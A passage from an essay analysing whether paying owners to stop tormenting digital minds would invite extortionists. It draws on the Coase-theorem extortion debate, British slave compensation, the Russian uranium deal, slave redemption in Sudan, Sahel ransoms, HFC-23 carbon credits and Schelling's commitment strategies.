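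Refusing may be even worse. Suppose 20 opportunists have entered and bound themselves to act, as Dennis did when he gave his AI its orders. If the buyers stop paying, the opportunists do harm worth 2,000 and the ten sadists do the 1,000 they would have done anyway. The buyers lose 3,000, three times what they would have lost if nobody had been able to pay. Paying all 30 sellers would have cost them 600.

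### Do the premises hold?

Opportunists don't need to be certain of payment. One who is only bluffing loses the 5 he spent if the buyers refuse, so he should enter if the chance of payment is above 1 in 4. One who has bound himself to carry out the threat, and would lose another 10 by doing so, should enter only if the chance is above 1 in 2. But if he has changed his own mind so that he would get pleasure worth 2 from the harm, a chance above 1 in 6 is enough. Buyers known to refuse six demands in ten would therefore deter the opportunist who would lose 10 by carrying out his threat, but not the one who is bluffing or the one who would enjoy the harm.

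A public offer makes payment seem more likely, but opportunists can make threats without one. Anyone who knows that the buyers would lose 100 can guess that they might pay 20 to avoid the loss. Forethought notes that very little has been written publicly about such threats, because learning about them can sometimes make them more likely. Secrecy would be hard to maintain in a market where AI delegates constantly search for deals.

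Most people would presumably not fake a record of cruelty, or alter their own minds, for a profit of 15. But in a society of a million owners, 200 opportunists would be only one owner in 5,000. It is uncertain how many people would respond to such an offer, and the best evidence comes from ransoms and subsidies.

The prospect of payment can also keep sincere sellers from reforming. Ord observes that if Paul is known to be interested in moral trade, and many such trades concern vegetarianism, it is especially hard to know whether he would have given up meat anyway. Paul might even delay giving it up until someone offers him something in return. If three of the ten sadists were about to lose interest in cruelty but kept it up to sell, the buyers' 200 would avert harm worth only 700, and the buyers would break even at 25 opportunists instead of 40.

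Buyers could deter opportunists by asking for better proof. If convincing the buyers cost 25, no opportunist would do it for a payment of 20. However, opportunists might provide that proof by actually being cruel. Suppose each of 20 opportunists does harm worth 30 to establish a record. The buyers then suffer 600 of harm before anybody sells, and pay another 600 to the 30 sellers. Their total loss is 1,200, compared with 1,000 if nobody could pay.

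Buyers could also offer less. No opportunist would spend 5 to earn 4.50, so if the sadists would accept 4, buyers could pay all ten 4.50 each without attracting anyone else. This gives buyers a practical reason, in addition to Nozick's moral one, to pay sellers no more than they lose by stopping. A lower offer works for an impulsive sadist who wants a small sum today, but not for someone like Bruno, who would refuse any price low enough to discourage imitators.

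Better inspection would discourage bluffers. If an inspector exposed more than three quarters of them, and buyers paid only the rest, a bluffer could expect to receive less than the 5 he spent. An opportunist who has bound himself to carry out his threat has less to fear from exposure, because the threat works even on buyers who know why he made it. The fourth premise therefore matters for bluffers, but opportunists like Dennis can profit without it unless buyers are willing to refuse and suffer the harm.

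### Money, effort and harm

With 40 opportunists, the buyers pay 1,000. The sadists receive 200 and the opportunists 800. The opportunists spent 200 on looking dangerous, so their profit is 600.

If everyone's resources count equally, the 600 has only changed hands. But buyers who would have used it to help people have good reason to see it as a loss, especially since it now belongs to people who were prepared to threaten torture for money. The 200 is lost to everyone. Opportunists might spend it on torture chambers, or on research into how much each buyer would pay and which kinds of suffering distress buyers most. Buyers may have to spend more on inspectors and defences.

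A fixed budget would cap the payments but could increase both the waste and the harm. Suppose the buyers set aside 1,000, enough to pay 50 sellers, and choose among the applicants at random because they all look alike. Bluffing opportunists will enter until there are 200 applicants and the chance of payment has fallen to 1 in 4. The 190 opportunists among them spend 950 on looking dangerous and receive 950 on average, so they make no profit as a group and everything the buyers pay them is wasted. On average, three quarters of the sadists also go unpaid and do harm worth 750.

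If the opportunists had committed themselves to carrying out their threats, and doing so placed no extra burden on them, about 142 of them would also go unpaid and do harm worth more than 14,000. Few would enter on those terms if they dreaded carrying out the threat, so the outcome would be catastrophic only if they didn't mind doing the harm or if they overestimated the budget.

Such mistakes are a likely reason for threats to be carried out. An opportunist may commit himself to a demand that the buyers can't meet, or approach a buyer who cares less about torment than he thought. He may also judge a buyer correctly but find that someone else now controls the budget.

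### Would people simply stop making offers?

Ord accepts that this problem could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. He compares it to the way insurance makes people careless because somebody else will pay for the damage. But he thinks moral trade is unlikely to do more harm than good, because people would stop making offers in an area if they strongly believed the offers were making things worse.

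His reply works best for a single far-sighted buyer who makes all the payments and suffers all the losses. If this buyer expects 20 opportunists, they should make the offer, since they will spend 600 to avert losses of 1,000. If they expect 200, they should not make it. If they think either no opportunists or 200 will enter, they should make the offer only if the chance of 200 is below 1 in 5. This buyer may guess wrong, but has no reason to adopt a policy they expect to do more harm than good.

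When there are many buyers, most of the cost of a payment falls on people other than the one who pays. Suppose each payment of 20 encourages six more opportunists, who will each demand 20 from somebody. Ignoring any further opportunists those payments attract, a single buyer would save 80 by paying and lose 120 later, so they should refuse. If the new demands fall evenly on 100 buyers, the one who pays saves 80 and can expect to lose only 1.20. Each of the 100 therefore has a reason to pay, although they would all be better off if nobody did. They may go on paying even if they all agree with Ord that the payments are making things worse.

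Not all the buyers have to make this mistake. Someone who counts each seller's harm as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 would think the policy worthwhile until there were 490 opportunists. The others might stop buying at 40, but opportunists could keep selling to the person who cared most.

Withdrawing an offer also does nothing to prevent demands. Ord's man who starts eating meat in the hope of payment can do little if nobody makes him an offer. But Dennis can write to the buyers and tell them what his AI will do if they don't pay. To make this unprofitable for him, they would have to refuse, knowing that he will carry out the threat.

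Even a far-sighted buyer finds this difficult once opportunists have bound themselves. Suppose 20 have done so and another 180 will follow if the buyer keeps paying. Paying everyone will eventually cost 4,200, while refusing everyone now will cost 3,000 in harm. The buyer should refuse if that would discourage the other 180. If only 100 more would follow, paying would cost 2,600 and would be better than refusing. In both cases, the buyer is worse off than if they had never paid anyone.

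The 180 also have to believe that the buyer has stopped for good. A buyer who pays the first 20 and then announces that there will be no more payments has just shown that they would rather pay than suffer the harm. Opportunists have good reason to expect the buyer to make the same decision next time, and if enough of them bind themselves on that assumption, the buyer may do so. A buyer would do better to make a binding commitment, before anyone enters, not to pay.

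Finally, buyers may find out too late that their offers are making things worse. If the number of sellers rises from 10 to 50, the 40 new sellers may be opportunists, or they may be sadists who kept their plans secret until there was something to gain by revealing them. The buyers are averting harm worth 5,000 for 1,000 if the new sellers are sadists, but gain nothing if they are opportunists.

### The economists' dispute over extortion

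Economists have argued about a similar problem since around 1960, when Ronald Coase proposed that people could often settle disputes over pollution and other nuisances by bargaining. Suppose a rancher's cattle do 100 of damage to a farmer's crops, and the rancher could prevent it with a fence that costs 60. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher builds the fence because it is cheaper. If it doesn't, the farmer can pay the rancher between 60 and 100 to build it, so the fence goes up either way. The general claim, known as the Coase theorem, is that if bargaining costs nothing, people will use resources efficiently whoever starts with the legal right.

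But if the farmer will pay for a fence, someone with no other reason to keep cattle might bring some just to be paid to remove them. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), a history of the controversy, quotes Stanislaw Wellisz's 1964 quip that Coase's analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects" for anyone who can be annoying enough. In 1970 Jerome Rothenberg predicted a highly profitable industry selling protection against harm.

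Even when the rancher has to pay for damage, a farmer can still be tempted to make threats. The farmer could threaten to plant crops worth 10 on the path the cattle take, even if growing them there would cost 11. The rancher, who would owe 10 for the trampled crops, might pay the farmer 5 not to plant them.

Coase heard the objection early. In his lecture *Blackmail*, published in 1988, he attributed it to David Cavers, a Harvard law professor who was a fellow at the same Stanford research centre as Coase in 1958–59. In a 1959 article, Coase excluded spending undertaken "solely to establish a claim" because it would undermine his conclusion about efficiency. He left this qualification out of his famous 1960 article, and Medema calls the omission a mystery.

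During the 1970s, economists in the United States and Australia debated extortion separately, apparently unaware of each other. Coase's defenders replied that extortion makes the outcome inefficient only if people use resources on it. Harold Demsetz in 1971, and Daly and Giertz in "Externalities, Extortion, and Efficiency" (1975), argued that people would not need to do so if bargaining were free. Donald Shoup objected that people who seek such payments inevitably use resources. Medema thinks Shoup's objection affects how relevant the Coase theorem is to the real world, but not whether it is valid.

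In the example with 200 opportunists, this defence applies to only part of the damage. If looking dangerous cost nothing, the opportunists would not waste 1,000, but the buyers would still pay 4,200 to avert 1,000 of harm. An economist can call that outcome efficient because the money is transferred, not lost, and nobody is tormented, but this would do little to reassure buyers who care what happens to the money.

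Demsetz also argued that competition between extortionists would drive their price down to zero. This might happen if buyers could pay one extortionist and ignore the rest. But each controls different victims, so paying Dennis doesn't protect the others' victims. If buyers had a limited budget, extortionists could compete for it by threatening more harm as well as by charging less. If two extortionists each ask for 20, paying the one who threatens harm worth 200 is a better bargain than paying the one who threatens harm worth 100.

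In 1978, Daniel Bromley published a comment on Daly and Giertz's article, and they replied. Demsetz published another reply on extortion that year. Looking back on the debate, Medema (2014) concludes in *A magnificent business prospect* that whether economists thought the theorem survived depended on the assumptions they built into their models.

### Who can enter

The environmental economist Allen Kneese had argued that paying polluters to cut pollution would reduce it as much as charging them for it, and that the two policies differed only in who ended up richer. David Bramhall and Edwin Mills replied in 1966 that this was true only in the short run. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, explains that payments raise polluters' profits, which attracts new firms and leads to more pollution, while charges lower profits and drive firms out. None of these firms has to deceive or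 threaten anyone. Likewise, an offer to pay cruel owners to stop might lead an owner with only a slight taste for cruelty to take it up in earnest, when they would otherwise have used their galaxy for something else.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi had raised the same concern in 1965, but in 1968 he decided that people could bargain over long-run problems just as they did over short-run ones. Warren Nutter defended the theorem differently that year, pointing out that a nuisance such as roaming cattle will exist in a competitive market only if the extra output is worth at least as much as the damage. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* reports that Nutter was flying to Rochester to present a paper against the theorem when Milton Friedman, who was sitting next to him, persuaded him that it was right. Nutter gave a talk defending it instead.

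Nutter's argument doesn't help much with opportunists, because Dennis's torture chambers produce nothing, while a rancher produces beef that can be worth more than the crops his cattle trample.

According to Medema, the problem depends on whether newcomers can enter freely. Suppose people near an airport pay it to reduce the noise. If all the suitable land is already owned, anyone opening a second airport there must buy some of it, at a price that already reflects the payments a new owner could expect. The current owners gain, but newcomers have no reason to enter. Medema thinks the same condition rules out extortion.

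Threatening torment requires only computing power and a way to be believed, so new owners can easily start doing it. Buyers could stop one owner from returning with a new demand by purchasing a restriction that covered every specified harm on everything that owner ever held, but other owners could still make threats. To prevent this, buyers would have to fix a list of people they would pay and persuade everyone else that they would never pay anyone outside it.

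In 1971, Herbert Mohring and J. Hayden Boyd noted that people benefit from the legal rights in these disputes only if they carry on a particular activity. A payment to every owner, cruel or not, would give nobody a reason to become cruel. But paying 20 to each of a million owners would cost 20 million, while the ten sadists would do harm worth only 1,000.

### If bargaining became nearly free

Even if advanced AI removed nearly all the transaction costs of bargaining, as the Coase theorem requires, extortion would not necessarily disappear. Easier negotiation makes threats easier to deliver as well as trades easier to arrange, and Medema reports a suggestion that free communication could make agreement less likely for this reason.

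Medema defends a version of the theorem in which information is free too, so everyone knows everything relevant about everyone else. Buyers would then never pay a bluffer. Medema goes further and says that perfect information effectively rules out manipulation by threats. That is hard to accept in Dennis's case, because he bound himself before the buyers could respond, and knowing this doesn't let them change his orders.

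When bargainers have private information, the party with the legal right tends to get too much of what it wants. McKelvey and Page, in work that Medema describes, showed that bargaining then leaves too much pollution if polluters hold the rights, and too little if their victims do. If the legal default lets owners torment the minds they create, this result suggests that buyouts would leave more torment than people would agree to if everyone's motives were known. The severity of this problem may depend on whether AI improves people's ability to read each other's intentions faster than it makes threats easier to send.

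### Losing without an executed threat

Buyers who always pay may never see a threat carried out, but they can still lose nearly everything. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion. They would pay less scrupulous owners and never receive such payments themselves.

The people who care most about suffering are also the most profitable to threaten. Suppose a group of them gives up a fifth of its remaining wealth each time new opportunists threaten to torment someone. After ten rounds, the group has about 11 percent of its original wealth. An outsider might think the policy had worked, since nobody had been tormented.

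How bad this would be depends on how value adds up. Suppose well-meaning owners start with half of all resources and use them in the best possible way, while everyone else's uses are a hundredth as good. If the best possible future is worth 1, this future is worth 0.505 on the linear view. If opportunists then take four fifths of the well-meaning owners' resources and use them no better than everyone else does, its value falls to 0.109. On a bounded view that needs only a thousandth of all resources to be used well, the future is still worth 1, because the well-meaning owners keep a tenth of all resources.

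## What past payments to end harm have done

Governments, charities and families have paid people to free slaves, give up weapons, release hostages and destroy greenhouse gases. These payments worked best when sellers could not profitably create more of the harm they were paid to end. A British slave owner in 1833 could not import more slaves to sell to Parliament, but a kidnapper who receives a ransom can take another hostage.

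| What the buyers wanted | Price | Could sellers create more to sell? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom for about 800,000 slaves in British colonies | £20 million | Hardly at all | Slavery ended, after four years of forced "apprenticeship" |
| 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian warheads | About $17 billion | Yes, but the deal fixed the amount | All of it became reactor fuel |
| Freedom for slaves in Sudan | About $50 each | Yes, by raiding villages | Thousands went free, but raiders may have captured more people |
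| Release of hostages in the Sahel | Usually $4–6 million for a foreigner | Yes, by kidnapping | Hostages went free, and kidnapping continued |
| Destruction of the waste gas HFC-23 | Up to €24 per credit | Yes, by making more gas | Some plants made extra gas and destroyed it for money |

### Slavery in the British colonies

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so by 1833 Caribbean plantation owners had gone a quarter of a century without a legal supply of captives from Africa. The navy pursued smugglers, and colonies had begun to register slaves, which made it harder to hide new arrivals. Owners could still claim the children of the women they held, but deaths outnumbered births in most sugar colonies.

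The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 granted slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the British government's annual spending, or roughly £25 for each slave. The officials who divided the money used sale prices from 1822 to 1830 to value the slaves at about £45 million, so owners received a little under half of that value. Using old prices also kept owners from increasing the bill by bidding up the price of slaves once they heard about the plan.

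The enslaved people received no money, and the Act made them provide part of their owners' compensation through labour. On 1 August 1834, children under six became free, but everyone else became an "apprentice" who had to work for their former owner without wages for up to 45 hours a week. Apprenticeship was to last six years for field workers and four for others. Antigua and Bermuda had no apprenticeship. In the other Caribbean colonies, it ended for everyone on 1 August 1838, after resistance from the apprentices and a campaign in Britain.

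We know unusually well what this purchase achieved, because owners had to file claims that officials could check against the registers. We are less sure what would have happened without the money. Parliament could legally have freed the slaves without paying. But many owners and their creditors sat in Parliament, and the government had raised its offer to owners from a £15 million loan to a £20 million grant. A large slave rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 had also convinced many people in Britain that slavery could not last. The payment may therefore have brought freedom forward by anywhere from a few years to a great many.

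Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 compensated slave owners and made slavery illegal in the colonies it covered, so an owner there could not take the money and buy new slaves. A private purchase could not have prevented that. The Act's main gap was that it left out the East India Company's territories and Ceylon, where slavery continued for another decade.

### Uranium from Russian warheads

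In 1993 the United States agreed to purchase 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 weapons. Russian plants diluted the uranium, and American power companies used it as fuel. For much of the next two decades it supplied about a tenth of US electricity. The two governments expected the deal to be worth $12 billion, but Russia had earned about $17 billion by the time the last shipment left in 2013.

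Russia still had enrichment plants, so it could have made more weapons-grade uranium to dilute and sell. It had little reason to, because the agreement covered only 500 tonnes and the price was roughly what the uranium was worth as reactor fuel. Enriching uranium to weapons grade and diluting it again takes more work than making fuel directly, so ordinary fuel would have been more profitable, although American trade restrictions limited how much of it Russia could sell.

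The buyers also got fuel that power companies needed anyway, so most of the money was not a sacrifice for disarmament. The swap with Agnes was similar, because her galaxies were worth buying even for people who didn't care about torment.

American inspectors visited the Russian plants, and instruments there measured the uranium as it was diluted. This was good evidence that weapons-grade material had become fuel, but the inspectors did not watch Russia dismantle the warheads. Russia was already retiring old warheads under arms-control agreements, and it kept thousands of weapons and hundreds of tonnes of similar uranium. The purchase therefore removed material that somebody might have stolen or reused, but it may not have left Russia with fewer usable warheads than it would otherwise have had.

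### Buying freedom in Sudan

During Sudan's civil war, northern militias raided southern villages and enslaved people they captured. In the 1990s, Christian charities began buying slaves to free them. An economics textbook from Macmillan describes how Jay Williams, a Harvard student, flew to Sudan in 2000 and worked with Christian Solidarity International to free 4,000 people. Donations came from across the United States, including from a fourth-grade class in Denver. Another charity, Christian Freedom International, objected that these purchases could make the situation worse.

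The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed this objection in a chapter of Appiah and Bunzl's *Buying Freedom* (2007). *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004), a draft of another chapter, summarises Karlan and Krueger's model. In it, charities add to the demand for slaves, which raises the price. People who want slaves for labour then buy fewer, as the charities hope, but raiders have a reason to capture more.

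Two examples from the textbook, *Slave Redemption Works Best* and *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, show how much depends on the raiders' response:

| | No charities | Charities buy, and raiders can't capture more people | Charities buy, and raiders can capture more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a slave | $15 | $50 | $30 |
| People captured | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
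| People the charities free | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| People left in slavery | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |

In the last column, the charities free 1,600 people, twice as many as in the previous column, but raiders captured 1,200 people only because the charities raised the price. The number of people enslaved therefore falls by 400. This reduction costs the charities $48,000, or $120 per person, compared with $40,000, or $50 per person, when raiders can't capture more people.

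More generally, suppose that when the price rises by 1 percent, people who want slaves for labour buy d percent fewer and raiders capture s percent more. A small programme that frees 100 people then reduces the number left in slavery by 100 × d/(d + s) and causes 100 × s/(d + s) extra captures. If s is three times d, as it roughly is in the textbook's example, freeing 100 people reduces the number in slavery by 25 and leads raiders to capture 75 more.

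In this model the charities never increase the number of people left in slavery, because they free everyone they buy and every 100 people freed lead to at most 100 extra captures. This is more encouraging than the opportunist case, where buyers could end up far worse off than if nobody could pay. But the comparison leaves out what happens during a raid. If raiders burn houses, kill villagers and rape captives, a captive freed a month later has still suffered terribly. Rogers and Swinnerton conclude that whether redemption does good overall depends critically on what people suffer during and just after capture. An opportunist who torments minds to establish a record before selling does the same kind of damage.

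Defenders of redemption argued that it could not be encouraging raids, because the price of a slave had not risen. The scholar Jok Madut Jok reported that the price stayed at around $50 after the foreign charities arrived, and one worker for Christian Solidarity International said he would not pay more than that. In the simple supply-and-demand model, a steady price would suggest that nothing had changed.

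Rogers and Swinnerton show that this reasoning fails if it takes raiders time to find a buyer. Suppose a slave's labour is worth 100 to anybody who uses it. A slaveholder will not sell for less than 100. A raider has already borne the cost of the capture and only wants to sell, so if he and a buyer are equally good at bargaining, they agree on 50. If he has a 1 in 12 chance of finding a buyer each month, he expects to wait a year. If charities double that chance, he expects to wait six months. For a raider who discounts the future at 5 percent a month, 50 received after a year is worth about 28 at the time of capture, and 50 received after six months is worth about 37. Raiding becomes more profitable, so raiders do more of it, even though the price hasn't changed.

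This also means that charities paying the going rate may reach only people whom raiders have just captured. Nobody who already uses a slave will sell for 50 when the slave's labour is worth 100. Paying more can be safer, because at slightly above 100 slaveholders would start to sell and raiders would have to compete with them for buyers. Raiding would then become less profitable, unless the new price were high enough to make up for the longer wait for a buyer. People who pay to end torment might likewise do better to make generous offers to owners who are already tormenting people, if those owners' sales would leave opportunists with fewer buyers.

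There seems to be no reliable count of how many people raiders captured because charities were buying. The raids were also a weapon in the war, so many would have happened without the payments. In 2002 journalists reported that some of the people sold to charities were villagers pretending to be slaves. The charities disputed this, but if it was true, some sellers had increased the number of people they could offer without capturing anyone.

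### Ransoms

In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the US ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. It released 40 for the German ambassador the next June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after his abduction in December. In Argentina the government refused to bargain, but companies paid ransoms for their employees. Guerrillas there switched from officials to executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Guerrillas in neighbouring Uruguay needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, which those in Argentina could get from a single kidnapping.

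These cases come from *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a RAND Corporation report by a researcher who had studied kidnappings since the early 1970s and had helped to arrange ransoms. The cases suggest that paying encourages more kidnapping, but others in the report make this less clear. Uruguay refused to make concessions, yet kidnappings continued there, partly because the guerrillas wanted publicity. Brazil followed each release with mass arrests. Kidnapping declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s as their governments crushed the groups responsible, often brutally.

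In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) produced the best-known statistical estimate of the effect. They compared kidnappings of citizens from three sets of countries, the last two of which overlap: the United States and Britain, which say they never pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries that reportedly do pay, including France, Germany and Italy. They modelled the number of kidnappings each month, allowing the underlying rate to jump at dates inferred from the data, and estimated how the rate changed when kidnappers won a ransom or another concession.

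Brandt and colleagues found that such successes led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the set of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 percent.

Countries that pay and countries that refuse differ less in practice than in their public statements. According to figures from this study that Jenkins reproduces, kidnappers won concessions between 2001 and 2013 in 24 percent of cases involving the ten paying countries, nearly 11 percent of cases involving Americans and a little over 10 percent of cases involving Britons. When a government refuses to pay, a family, an employer or another government may pay instead.

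Jenkins is more sceptical that refusing helps. Kidnappers may not know a government's policy, may not believe it, or may want something other than money. A database of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2016 lists 356 kidnapped Americans and 149 Britons, compared with 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. These figures aren't adjusted for how many people from each country lived or travelled in dangerous places. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study of Western hostages taken since 2001, also found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

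It is much easier to see that paying ransoms frees hostages. New America researchers found that jihadist groups freed about eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Part of the gap may exist because jihadists were at war with the United States and Britain and had reasons besides money to kill their citizens.

Comparing nationalities may also be a poor test of whether ransoms encourage kidnapping. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they come across, a French ransom makes kidnapping Americans more attractive too. French and American citizens could then be kidnapped at similar rates even if every ransom led to more kidnappings. As with the group of 100 buyers, the country that pays gets its citizens back, but the extra danger is shared by everyone.

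The estimate from Brandt and colleagues has a different weakness. A group that is growing stronger may collect more ransoms and take more hostages, even if the ransoms aren't the reason it takes more. Jenkins thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it. Paying can encourage kidnapping even if refusing doesn't prevent it, because once a few buyers have shown that hostages are valuable, one government's refusal may not deter kidnappers.

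The largest recent ransom shows how hard it is to tell whether ransoms cause more kidnappings. In late 2025 JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, received about $50 million for a member of the Emirati royal family it had kidnapped in Mali. AFP's *Royal ransoms, a top money-maker for Mali's jihadist kidnappers* (2025) reports that kidnappers had taken at least 22 foreigners in the country between May and October. The previous record was 13 in all of 2022. JNIM received the money at the end of the May to October period, so this ransom can't have caused the increase. Earlier ransoms may have contributed, but JNIM also wanted to scare off foreign investors and weaken the government.

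JNIM's use of the money is clearer. David Lewis of Reuters reported in August 2026 that, according to a team of UN experts, the ransom played a key part in financing the group's offensive across Mali. Some of it went to al-Qaeda's leaders and to its branch in Yemen. The experts didn't explain how they had traced the money. If they are right, the payment that freed a hostage also funded part of a war. Buyers face the same problem when a cruel owner can use the payment to inflict more torment.

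Researchers have only begun to measure this second kind of damage. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who compared attacks by JNIM with attacks by a rival group linked to Islamic State. In the 90 days after each of two ransoms, JNIM's attacks became more frequent or more intense relative to its rival's. Two payments are too few to support a general rule. In *Paying terrorist ransoms*, Davis and Wilner (2022) studied three other cases and found that the relationship between ransoms and attacks varied widely and that there might be none.

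Kidnappers can also target people other than wealthy foreigners. The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry* describes frequent, profitable abductions of local civilians around Lake Chad. Kidnappers usually release them after taking motorbikes, phones and animals, or after collecting a ransom. Even if a country withdrew all its citizens from the region, kidnappers would still have millions of people to choose from.

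### Making gas in order to destroy it

The clearest evidence that sellers will produce more harm to be paid for ending it comes from the chemical industry. Factories that make the refrigerant gas HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 20 years. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to companies and governments with emissions targets. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned thousands of credits.

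The buyers paid far more than the work cost. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that factories could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At that price, a factory that earned 12,000 credits for destroying one tonne would have received more than €288,000 for work that cost less than €12,000. Nineteen HFC-23 projects earned more than 540 million credits, about a third of all those issued under the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in developing countries.

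A factory in this position can profit by making gas that nobody needs and destroying it. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories in the scheme produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't earn credits. This comes close to applying the motive test directly, because it compares what the same factories did with and without the prospect of payment.

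A parallel scheme covered countries that had their own emissions targets, including Russia. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied three Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. They found that the amount of waste gas rose dramatically between 2008, when the credits began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The projects originally included safeguards against this. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that the projects removed these safeguards from their official documents in 2011 and raised production of the gases to unprecedented levels.

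Waste gas jumped after the safeguards disappeared, but Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that production of the main chemicals at two or more of the plants did not rise to match. This is hard to explain unless the factories were responding to the credits, rather than simply producing more. Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, rejected the findings.

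The factories destroyed the extra gas, so it did not warm the planet. The credits caused the damage by letting buyers emit more carbon dioxide without any real reduction elsewhere to offset it. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) looked at every kind of project in the scheme that covered Russia. They estimated that about three quarters of the credits were unlikely to represent extra reductions, and that global emissions may have been about 600 million tonnes higher as a result. Some of those credits went to projects that would have happened anyway, so not all of that increase would have come from factories producing gas in order to be paid to destroy it.

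Regulators can limit such payments based on a seller's past behavior, but sellers may anticipate this too. The Clean Development Mechanism based its limits on production between 2001 and 2004, and some factories increased production in those years, which entitled them to more credits later. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by the research institute Resources for the Future found that the scheme gave these factories too many credits and others too few, so the errors may have roughly cancelled out. In that case, the climate accounts would be roughly accurate overall, but the factories that increased production would still have profited from it.

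A lower price would have been a more direct remedy, as it can be against opportunists. If buyers had paid only the cost of destroying the gas, the factories could have covered their expenses but gained nothing by making more. The uranium deal avoided the problem in a similar way, since Russia could not earn much by producing new weapons-grade uranium and diluting it.

### How far these cases apply to cruel owners

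Almost none of these sellers valued the harm itself. British planters wanted profits from sugar, and the chemical companies weren't trying to warm the planet. Payment could replace what they gained from the harm because they did it for money. That isn't true of a sadist who cares only about real suffering, and none of these cases involves such a person accepting a payment and stopping. The cases are better evidence about opportunists, who also do harm for money, and they suggest that opportunists respond quickly to payment when nobody prevents them.

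The kidnappers most resemble the fanatical owners. JNIM wants to overthrow Mali's government and impose its version of Islamic law, yet it took $50 million for a hostage and reportedly spent the money on its war. The deal didn't require JNIM to give up its cause, which may explain why it accepted money when absolutists in the experiments reacted to such offers with anger. Islamic State, which had similar aims, ransomed some hostages and killed others on camera to attract recruits. Jenkins adds that terrorists sometimes make demands they know the other side will refuse, to give themselves an excuse to kill. A fanatic may therefore be willing to sell particular victims but refuse any deal that would end the harm.

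Governments also made both of the successful purchases. Britain had spent decades closing the slave trade, had lists of the people it was freeing, and could punish anyone who went on holding them. The United States dealt with another government and had inspectors inside that government's plants. The charities in Sudan couldn't arrest raiders, and a hostage's family can't stop a kidnapper from taking somebody else's child. So it is hard to tell how much of the success came from a limited supply and how much from enforcement. In Britain's case the two can't really be separated, because enforcement had limited the supply.

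Jenkins found that kidnapping depended most on whether the authorities caught the kidnappers and broke up their groups. In the United States, families routinely paid ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping stayed uncommon because the kidnappers were likely to go to prison. Paying people to refrain from harm may be reasonably safe where making threats is dangerous and unprofitable for most who try it. But a cruel owner with a well-defended star system might not face that risk.

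Owners could also increase the supply of victims far faster than any of these sellers did. A slave raider had to reach a village and a factory had to run its machines, but an owner with enough computing power could copy a mind thousands of times in an afternoon. Paying for each mind's release would give the owner a reason to make more. A restriction on everything the owner ever held would avoid this only if somebody could count the minds.

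## Refusing to pay and making threats less harmful

Opportunists threaten harm to get paid, so they would not threaten buyers they were sure would refuse. Buyers who convinced everyone that they would never pay could therefore deter opportunists without having to refuse any.

But once someone has made a threat, refusing to pay looks foolish. Suppose an opportunist has ordered his AI to do harm that the buyers consider as bad as losing 100, unless they pay him 20. He can guess that they would rather lose 20, whatever they said beforehand.

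### Making surrender expensive

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can strengthen their position by giving up options. A buyer who has locked away everything they own can't pay an extortionist, so the extortionist has no reason to threaten them. This works only if the extortionist learns about it before making a threat. People who can't receive messages have similar protection, because nobody can deliver a demand to them.

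Threateners, too, can commit themselves to carrying out their threats. Schelling observed that extortionists use thugs and sadists as collectors because victims expect such people to hurt them even when doing so will no longer bring in money. An opportunist who alters his own mind to love cruelty makes his threats credible in the same way.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion succeed, suggests that a target can deliberately make giving in worse for itself. A government that announces it will never give in, for instance, would lose credibility by doing so. Buyers could also deposit 90 units of money with a third party, who will destroy the money if they ever pay an extortionist. Paying 20 would then cost them 110, so they would rather suffer harm worth 100. An opportunist could get around this by threatening harm worth 120. He might also carry out part of his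 threat to show that he is serious, as the essay points out, so buyers who refuse to pay may still suffer some harm.

### Choosing a policy for others to predict

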